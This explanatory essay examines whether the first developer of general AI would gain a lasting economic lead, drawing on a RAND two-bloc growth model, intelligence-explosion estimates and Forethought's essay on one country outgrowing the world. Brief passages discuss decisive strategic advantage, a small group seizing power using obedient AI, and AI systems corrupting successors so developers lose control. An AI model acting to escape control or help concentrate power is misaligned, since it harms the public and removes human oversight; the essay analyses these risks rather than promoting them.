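# Economic first-mover advantage from general AI, and the incentives to conceal breakthroughs

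## What would it mean to win by being first to general AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than one task such as translation or chess. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat their progress as a contest between nations. Much discussion of this contest assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a large and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the American research organisation RAND, describe a possible all-out race in which each side expects the first state to reach AGI to hold an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They think such a race would itself endanger the United States.

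Belief in a first-mover advantage from AGI affects what people are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who held this belief recommended a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

The economic version of the belief is that the winner would come to dominate production and income, whatever happened to the military balance. The words "AGI", "first" and "win" all need clearer definitions before anyone can judge this claim.

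### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still do not agree on how to measure AGI. The 2026 paper, written at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social understanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57% on that scale.

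OpenAI instead defines AGI by the work it can do. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). This kind of definition is the useful one for questions about production and income, so AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do. Some economic models make the much stronger assumption that machines can do the physical work as well. Conclusions that rest on that assumption do not necessarily apply to AI that can do only cognitive work.

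People disagree about whether anyone has already built general AI (AGI). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) treats his words as marketing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said flatly that AGI had arrived, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times.

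Some evidence supports Legg's view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee. The test covers only one small employer and models available to outsiders. Still, it suggests that public models had not reached the work-based threshold in November 2026. It also suggests a problem with describing the pursuit of general AI as a race, since there is no agreed threshold for winning and a company can declare that it has won when the announcement suits it.

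### Where first-mover advantages come from, and how firms lose them

The idea of a first-mover advantage comes from business research. *First Mover Advantage*, an encyclopedia entry by Lieberman (2010), defines it as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. In writing about AI, the phrase has a slightly wider meaning and refers to a time-limited lead that comes from being first to a technology.

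*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the classic survey of the theory and evidence, lists three sources of advantage. A pioneer can lead in technology because it learns by producing and may win the patents. It can acquire scarce inputs, such as raw materials or good locations, before its rivals do. Its customers may also face costs in switching to a later brand, since they have already trained staff and bought equipment to suit the first one.

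These sources of advantage have plausible counterparts in AI. A company with many users sees more of what its systems get wrong. A company with early income can reserve chips, electricity and data centres that later entrants will need. A bank that has rebuilt its back office around one supplier's models will be reluctant to change supplier. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a later chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), adds network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

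The 1988 survey also describes the benefits of coming later. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching customers to want the product. They can wait until the pioneer's experiments have shown what works and what sells. New technology can open another way into the market, as personal computers did at the expense of Digital Equipment Corporation, the pioneer of the minicomputer. Finally, inertia makes incumbents slow to adapt when conditions change.

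UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* quotes Lieberman's conclusion after almost four decades that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". Lieberman and Montgomery cite work by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. They also cite a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Earlier research had made pioneers look more successful partly because failed pioneers were missing from the data. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed.

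This finding is a good reason to begin with some scepticism about AI leads, particularly as later studies found that pioneers do best where technology changes slowly, and AI changes quickly. But the finding is about averages, and some exceptions look relevant. Samsung kept its lead through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high profits it earned at the start of each one. The research also concerns firms whose products could not help design their own successors, whereas an AI system might.

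### First at what?

Lieberman and Montgomery complain that people who talk about first movers seldom say what the firm was first to do. It might have been the first to develop the technology, sell a product, or build up a market. In AI, these could easily be three different companies or countries.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its originator to others through trade, copying, hiring, publication or theft. Deployment is the extent to which an economy puts AI to productive use, as distinct from how capable its best system is. If a Chinese laboratory matches the best American model within six months, the technology has diffused. If Chinese factories and offices then use it for twice as much of their work as American ones do, China leads in deployment without ever having led in capability, and most of the extra output will be Chinese. The same would hold with the countries reversed.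 For much the same reason, RAND (2026), in a paper on national competition, treats the race to develop AGI, the race to adopt AI across the economy and the race to use it for military power as separate contests.

### Three meanings of winning

People who say that the first mover will win may mean that it will gain a temporary lead, a decisive economic advantage or a decisive strategic advantage. These outcomes differ so much that evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

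A lead in AI is usually temporary. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 from its rival Anthropic (Lee, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, a newer Anthropic model shared first place.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself and that the follower can no longer close by its own efforts. For example, a country might spend its income from AI on more computing capacity than its rival can afford, earn more as a result, and end up with a hundred times the rival's income and the gap still widening.

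Sytsma insists that such an advantage is not simply a large first-mover advantage. It depends on whether the forces that widen the gap between countries are stronger than the forces that close it, which Sytsma's model examines. For example, if a leader's income starts 100% above its rival's and the gap halves every five years, the gap is about 6% after twenty years. If a leader starts only 10% ahead but the gap doubles every five years, it is 160% ahead after twenty years.

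The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. A state would have such an advantage if weapons designed by its AI could disarm every other state before any could strike back.

An economic lead could in principle grow into this. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a country that grows to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. A state that dominated the world could also arrange the world's economy to suit itself. But neither kind of advantage implies the other. Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity that rests on resources, separate from any political intention to use it. A country could also be much richer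 than its neighbours and still be deterred by their nuclear weapons.

### Four things a developer can hide

A pioneer that wants to keep its lead has an interest in slowing the spread of its technology. Lieberman lists secrecy, along with patents and rapid learning, as a way to keep technology proprietary, but adds that such an advantage is hard to maintain where progress is fast.

It is less obvious what the pioneer should keep secret. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a developer can be open to different degrees about its code, science, data, capabilities or goals. A developer with a breakthrough has four things it might conceal: the fact that the system exists, how capable it is, how the developer made it, and the trained model itself. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights, which hold what the system has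 learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it.

A developer can conceal one of the four (a model's existence, capabilities, weights or training method) without concealing the others. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, customers know the model exists and can measure what it does, but the weights stay on the company's servers and the training method may remain private. A developer that releases the weights for others to run and adapt can still keep its data and training code private. A laboratory might publish a method but keep the model, so rivals would have to pay for the computing needed to train their own. Or it might admit to having a new model but withhold the test results, so rivals would not know how much of a threat it is. Even saying nothing about a system does not guarantee that the method stays secret, because the researchers who devised it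 can take jobs elsewhere.

Revealing a capability can also help competitors reproduce the method behind it. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that spends extra computing on reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance rose with that computing, and in Forethought's view the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Paying customers can learn more by training their own models on the answers they receive, a practice known as distillation. A developer who wants to protect a method may therefore have to hide the capability as well, which is difficult to do while selling it.

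### The position in December 2026

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead in AI at the end of 2026, with Google close behind. Their latest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, top Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on a different set of professional tasks but rates it poorly at software engineering. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell, as Axios reported of OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

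Would the country or company that reaches AGI first long dominate production and income, or would its rivals catch up, as followers usually have? And would it benefit from hiding its breakthrough?

Secrecy can prolong a lead, but it can also forgo the sales and trade that make a lead profitable. A developer can use a hidden system internally, for instance on research, but cannot sell it without revealing it. Without customers, the developer loses the lessons of wide use and the switching costs that would have kept those customers, both of which are on Lieberman and Montgomery's list of first-mover advantages. A country faces a similar choice. In Forethought's example, the US government stops American firms from selling their most advanced technologies abroad. National income falls, but America's share of future world output rises because other countries have less to copy.

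## When does an early lead grow instead of fading?

Much writing on AGI stresses either the forces that widen a lead or the forces that close it. In February 2026, Sytsma published a RAND model that combines both. Tom Davidson of Forethought had already argued that a country could come to dominate simply by growing faster than everyone else. The RAND model is about what would keep one country growing faster when its rival can copy it.

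### Four gaps between two blocs

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and either could be a single country. Sytsma tracks only the gaps between them, not how rich each becomes in absolute terms. The model includes gaps in technology (how good each bloc's AI is), deployment, hardware such as chips and data centres, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The gaps in technology, deployment and capital together determine the gap in income. Hardware matters because it limits deployment.

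Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. A gap of zero means parity, 0.7 is roughly a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold one. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, and its wider use of AI gives it three times as much effective labour per person. Its income per person will then be six times the follower's if investment keeps up. If capital adjusts slowly, income per person will start at only about 3.5 times the follower's and approach six times as the leader adds buildings and machines.

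| Gap | What widens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The leader learns from wide use of its AI; in an intelligence explosion, better AI also speeds up its research | Copying and the follower's own research |
| Deployment | Better AI is worth using for more tasks | Saturation of the leader's market, licensing, imitation, and any shortage of hardware |
| Hardware | The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres | The follower's investment, technology transfer and new supply chains |
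| Capital | A growing income gap, which draws capital after it | A shrinking income gap |

Each of the first three gaps has a natural rate of change, λ (lambda). If λ is negative, the gap closes when nothing else acts on it. At −0.14 a year, for instance, it halves in about five years. Sytsma gives the leader an unexplained boost in technology, deployment and hardware for a few months or years, then lets it fade. Whether the leader has a decisive economic advantage depends on how the gaps change after that.

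### The conditions for a growing lead

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. Better technology leads to wider deployment, at a strength Sytsma calls ρ (rho). Wider deployment produces lessons that improve the technology, at a strength called β (beta). This is the deployment flywheel, which the RAND report mostly calls the development flywheel. Working against it are λx, the rate at which the technology gap closes by itself, and λz, the rate for deployment. The lead grows if

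**β × ρ > λx × λz**

For an early lead to grow, the learning effect times the deployment effect must exceed the product of the closing rates of the technology gap and the deployment gap. Both closing rates are normally negative, so their product is positive. The effects multiply because extra users must improve the leader's AI, and the better AI must then attract more users. A leader that learns a great deal from each user gains little if its better AI attracts no more users.

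In an intelligence explosion, this condition is always met. The model represents an explosion as a positive λx, which means a technology gap widens by itself. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so the lead grows however weak the flywheel is.

The other condition applies when hardware is scarce. Nobody learns anything from AI that there are no chips to run, so the leader now learns only from as much use as its hardware allows. Income becomes important because it pays for more hardware. The strength of that effect is μ (mu), and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. The lead grows if

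**β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)**

For an early lead to grow here, the learning effect times the reinvestment effect must exceed the closing rate of the technology gap times the net closing rate of the hardware gap. Reinvestment appears on both sides because hardware earns income that buys more hardware, which offsets part of the hardware gap's natural decline. For example, if the hardware gap would close at 0.2 a year and reinvestment adds 0.1, its net rate of change is −0.1. Multiplying that by the technology gap's rate of change, λx, which is also negative, gives the positive number that the left-hand side must exceed.

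Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes, sets of numbers chosen to represent different stories about AI rather than as estimates. In the "scaling wall", progress runs into limits and leads decay fast. In the "development flywheel", leads also decay fast, but learning from use is very strong. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. Putting these numbers into the two conditions gives the following results.

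| Archetype | Hardware plentiful: β × ρ against λx × λz | Hardware scarce: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02: lead grows |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead grows | 0.010 against 0.015: lead fades |

In the stable-gap case, a shortage of chips can protect the follower. The leader would pull away if the economy had enough chips, but with too few, its lead slowly shrinks. By the model's equations, the lead would take about thirty years to halve on a logarithmic scale.

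Scarce hardware may not protect the follower forever, because in the development flywheel it slows the lead's growth but doesn't stop it. The equations for this archetype imply that the gap in log income doubles about once a year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce. Each doubling squares the ratio of incomes, so even at the slower pace a twofold lead grows to fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold in less than fourteen years.

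Sytsma shows that when hardware is plentiful, how fast capital adjusts does not affect whether an early lead grows. It affects only how soon a lead in technology and deployment shows up fully in income, so slow investment gives the follower time.

The hardware loop can also work when the technology spreads fairly freely. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models with its R1 model, despite American export controls on chips. Sytsma points out in a shorter account of the research that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

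### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of β, ρ and the model's other parameters, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Half the runs had fast capital adjustment and half slow. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

Some of the ranges are based on evidence. The range for the deployment gap comes partly from the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. The hardware range reflects how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The reinvestment range runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of GDP a year, to a wartime-style mobilisation of 10%. But the ranges for β and ρ, on which the flywheel depends, run from zero to one, and Sytsma says these effects have no empirical precedent.

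In Sytsma's runs, the lead faded in about 20% to 24% of cases, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, and grew in the rest. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. To get from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. At that gap and the highest rate of reinvestment, the leader would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output on hardware.

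Longer head starts had little effect on whether a lead grew, but they made a growing lead more likely to become enormous. This is partly because the head starts can be very large. In a mid-range draw, technology and deployment each gain half a log unit a year. With fast capital, two years of that would make the leader's income about seven times the follower's before any of the loops took effect.

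In about 28% of all runs, the lead grew but never reached a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Many countries have lived for decades beside a neighbour 30% richer without anyone calling it dominance. Roughly four leads in five grow, but that figure includes these modest leads, so the hundredfold cases are the ones that matter.

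Of those 2,024 cases, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 were driven by hardware reinvestment, and 2 were driven by the flywheel alone. Sytsma reports that the hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to reach with an explosion, and sometimes only three, compared with about 14.5 years without one.

The flywheel does poorly even though its condition is easy to meet. A calculation from the published sampling ranges puts β × ρ above λx × λz in about 86% of draws without an explosion. But hardware rarely stays plentiful while deployment grows rapidly. Sytsma explains that runs that begin with a flywheel usually run short of hardware, and from then on whether the lead grows depends on the leader's ability to pay for more.

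### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma replayed the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, starting each from the point when the leader's income first became five times the follower's. The follower then adopted one of two policies and kept it for the rest of the 20 years.

"Full-stack denial" is meant to slow both the leader's research and its access to hardware, for instance through controls on chips and their supply chains. In the model, it weakens learning from use and reinvestment, worsens the hardware shortage and makes the technology and hardware gaps close faster. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on which suppliers count as trusted. It mainly weakens the link from better technology to wider use.

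| Policy, in its strong version | Hundredfold gap averted, with an explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When denial didn't prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 cases, so the difference between the two columns is more reliable than the exact values.

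Sytsma concludes that explosions are hard to stop once they start because these policies act mostly on deployment and hardware, while the divergence comes from research. That is right within the model, but the strength of the policies also matters. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5 in the explosion runs. In most of those runs, the technology gap therefore keeps widening on its own even under strong denial. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably do much better, though governments might not be able to achieve that. A follower trying to deny chips to a leader would first need some leverage over the leader's suppliers.

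Sytsma's report also argues that a weak policy adopted early works better than a strong one adopted late, because a policy that succeeds when the leader is twice as rich may fail when the leader is five or ten times as rich. This fits the explosion runs, where strong denial averted about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower began early. It fits the other runs less well, because a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective. At the fivefold point in those runs, strong denial averted about three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial did (92.8% against 30.1%). A follower that had missed the chance to act early would therefore still have good reason to try under those conditions.

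### Why the shares are not probabilities

These simulation results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a single number, so they do not show that the first country to build AGI has a roughly even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

That number is λx, the natural rate of change of the technology gap. It ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs include an intelligence explosion by assumption. Calculating from the report's tables, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. A positive λx guarantees a growing gap over the sampled ranges, so all the fading leads must come from the runs without an explosion. About 56% of those runs ended in convergence.

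If an explosion has a one-in-ten chance, about 13% of runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with 78% if it is certain. These figures depend on every other assumption in the model, including the invented ranges for learning and deployment, but they show how much the result depends on the chance of an explosion. For a reader who doubts that AI can speed up its own development enough to outrun copying, the model gives only about a one-in-twenty chance of such a gap, through the slower routes.

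The upper limit of 0.50 also looks fragile. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness about every six months, and supposes that automating research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma then counts half of the extra progress towards the technology gap, because other research attributes about half of AI's improvement to better algorithms, and assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying by the follower. No evidence supports this last assumption. If only a tenth survived, the same arithmetic would give an upper limit of about 0.2, and the share of runs that assume an explosion would fall from five-eighths to about two-fifths.

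The units also don't match. The arithmetic gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, in logarithmic units a year, but λx is supposed to be the proportional rate at which an existing gap grows. The two are equivalent only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If λx is a proportional rate, a small gap grows more slowly than the arithmetic implies, and a large one much faster.

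### How likely is an explosion?

Research from the second half of 2026 treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, but not a given. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They focus on the return to research effort, which compares the growth of the automated research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this return is above one and slows if it is below. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an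 explosion, but are probably getting close.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more cautious about the returns. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never do what one excellent researcher can, so AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks and, at the same time, do them with less computing. The central estimate for the first improvement is 3.45, comfortably above the threshold. For the second it is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

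Replacing the RAND model's five-eighths with 49% lowers the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from about 51% to about 41%. Even 41% is probably too high, because the two models define an explosion differently. Tadepalli asks whether AI research as a whole would accelerate without more computers or researchers. In the RAND model, a positive λx requires the gap between two blocs to widen by itself after the follower has copied what it can. If the leader's methods leaked within weeks, both blocs could have an explosion and the gap might stay small.

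Whether an early lead grows may also depend on computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. In the baseline estimate, it can do so easily enough for an intelligence explosion to go ahead on existing chips. But if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, and can't learn what they need from small experiments, a shortage of computing could hold back progress however many AI researchers there are. In a contest between countries, such a shortage would make the leader's existing chips more valuable but its research harder to accelerate.

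### How long could a gap keep widening?

In the RAND model, a positive λx stays positive for 20 years. If a leader's technology starts 10% better than its rival's and λx is 0.25, the middle of the explosion range, the lead in technology alone grows to 17% after two years and to more than a millionfold after 20. Most of the extreme results therefore depend on the process continuing undisturbed for much longer than most accounts of an intelligence explosion suppose.

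*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a reason to expect it to stop sooner. Each generation of AI has to exist before it can build the next, and the time between generations cannot shrink for ever. A training run, for example, can currently take three months or more. Ord shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, requires the time between generations to fall rapidly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without this, but probably only until developers can no longer shorten that time.

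Even so, Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. For example, if AI doubles in capability every six months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the follower is still six months behind, the leader is 64 times as capable. When progress slows to its old pace, the gap falls back to twofold. A short explosion would therefore give the leader a large but temporary advantage, and its economic importance would depend on how the leader used it. If the leader secured most of the world's new chips and power stations during those months, the hardware loop could then sustain its advantage.

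Sytsma accepts that the gap grows without limit partly because of the model's mathematics. If the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, as it plausibly would with more to copy, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. The current equations rarely produce a lead between modest and enormous. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one raises the share of runs that reach it by only about one percentage point.

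Copying may also be faster than the sampled range allows. At Sytsma's fastest rate, −0.30 a year, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, whereas recent leads in AI have tended to last months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower during rapid AI progress. In that model, the spread of algorithms closes about 10.6% of the capability gap every month, or roughly −1.28 a year, which is more than four times Sytsma's fastest rate. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from algorithms that spread from the leader.

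Neither Gan's figure nor RAND's is a measurement. Gan's follows from assuming that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, and Gan measures capability on a different scale. Still, the figure is worth trying in RAND's conditions. The development flywheel still diverges if hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.26), but now converges if hardware is scarce (0.09 against 0.13). The stable gap converges in both cases. Fast copying would not rule out a decisive economic advantage, but it would stop scarce hardware from producing a growing lead in the archetype Sytsma built to show that a lead can grow without an explosion.

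### If people remain necessary

The production side of the model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour in every task, including physical work. Sytsma defends this as a limiting case and tests it in an appendix where AI and people are imperfect substitutes.

In the appendix, when AI is scarce relative to people, 10% more AI adds much less than 10% to effective labour. The gain approaches 10% as AI comes to do most of the work. The feedback loops that run through deployment are therefore weak early on and reach full strength later. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution between AI and people would change the timing and shape of a decisive advantage but not rule it out.

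The appendix covers only economies in which AI can substitute for people, even if imperfectly. If the two are instead complements, some essential tasks still need a person, such as a technician to install the machine or an official whose signature the law requires. Under the appendix's formula, each addition of AI then contributes less than the one before, and total effective labour approaches a ceiling set by the number of people. With a moderate degree of complementarity, an economy that starts with equal effective amounts of human and AI labour could at most double its effective labour, however much AI it added. The leader could still gain from better technology in general, but deploying ever more AI would stop widening the income gap. For AI that can do only cognitive work, this case may be closer to reality than the one in the appendix.

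For several other simplifications, it is harder to tell which way they push the result. Each bloc produces a single good, so the model cannot show AI transforming software while leaving construction much as it was. The model also has no explicit trade in goods or AI services. Sytsma notes that if the leader exported products made with AI, both sides might benefit, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own AI. The shared benefit would narrow the income gap, but the weaker incentive could make the follower permanently dependent on the leader. With only two blocs, the model also leaves out allies who could pool resources with the follower and third countries the leader could win over as customers.

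Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. This assumption is most doubtful in the explosion runs, which account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Chan and colleagues warn that people would have fewer chances to find and fix problems as AI took over more of the research, and that faulty systems could corrupt their own successors. Stopping to check each generation would reduce the speed on which the leader's advantage depended, but without those checks the leader might lose control of the systems it relied on to make money.

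## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In the RAND model, most of the enormous gaps arise because one bloc's technology advances faster than the other's. Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how a country could become dominant without a technological lead. Even if two countries used the same AI, the one with the larger economy might grow so much faster that it ended up producing nearly everything.

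A country that gets richer today can buy more machines but not more people, and extra machines add less and less when there are too few workers to run them. Davidson, like Sytsma, assumes that AI and robots can do every job, including physical work, so the country could turn its income into workers as easily as into machines. This alone would make growth fast but steady, since twice as many machines and robots would produce twice as much. But a larger economy also pays for more research, and better technology makes each machine more productive. Growth would therefore be superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself would rise.

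### How the larger economy pulls away

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it would stay that way. In Davidson's superexponential version, each country's output instead follows the formula

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, and t is the number of years since then. A country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson gives no value for k. If k is 0.0002, economies that start with outputs of 100 and 50 grow as follows.

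| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 50 | 1% | 67% |
| 20 | 167 | 3.3% | 62.5 | 1.3% | 73% |
| 40 | 500 | 10% | 83 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 5,000 | 100% | 98 | 2% | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at year 50, so it can only describe growth until some resource runs out.

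The length of that phase matters most when the two sides start close together. In the example above, the larger economy passes 90% of the total when it is growing by about 16% a year, which is extraordinary but imaginable. If the two sides start at 51 and 49, the larger one reaches 90% only when its output is doubling about every four months. Davidson thinks robots and factories might eventually double within weeks, in which case even a slim majority would be enough to reach 90%. If growth levelled off at 20% a year, the side that started with 51% would end up with only a little over two-thirds of the total.

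### Trade and the need for half the world

The formula assumes that each country grows entirely from its own resources, but countries trade, so Davidson accepts that the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country had the same AI and the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest of the world without being outgrown.

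Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would take the American share from 25% to about 70%. His footnote applies the eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, rather than to the share itself. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, which gives the United States about 73% of the total. The same calculation for China, which starts at 1 to 4, gives two-thirds.

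The British precedent is weaker than it sounds because the rise cited in the footnote, from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution. But the United States would not need to match that rise. It would produce half of world output if it grew threefold relative to the rest of the world.

An alliance might already produce more than half of world output. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. That majority is fragile, since losing Australia alone would reduce it to 49%.

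A bloc with more than half of world output would still depend on outsiders for some goods. For example, making advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country cut off from them would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson replies that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If a break in trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

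This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would then produce the same amount. The outcome depends largely on which side makes the goods that are hardest to replace.

### Copying, and the precedent for the winners

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. If research in one country soon raises productivity everywhere, the larger economy loses the extra growth its research was supposed to bring.

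A government that wanted to keep its technology from spreading abroad would have to restrain its own companies. A foreign firm that buys an American robot can take it apart and learn how to build one. The seller gains from the sale, but the country as a whole loses some of its technological advantage. American companies also compete with one another for foreign customers, so none has much reason to hold back. Davidson concludes that stopping the spread would take a large and well-coordinated national effort.

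He doubts that the United States would make this effort in ordinary circumstances, partly because shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer would offend many Americans. He can imagine two exceptions. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, which would let it forbid any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. China could lead a similar bloc.

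The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that people sometimes take such risks, as plotters do in coups, and that AI might make binding promises possible. He puts more weight on two other replies, that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

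The reply about government power applies only to a single country, and no country has half of world output today. An alliance would have to rely on ideology or promises. Its smaller members would have good reason to worry because, on Davidson's figures, the United States would make up 49.5% of the allied bloc and would need only one partner to outgrow the other members.

### Can copying keep up?

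Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that copying a leader's technology would not speed up just because AI had sped up everything else, since spies and leakers would still be human and work at about the same pace as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Kokotajlo was writing about the power to take over the world, but the argument applies to economic output too.

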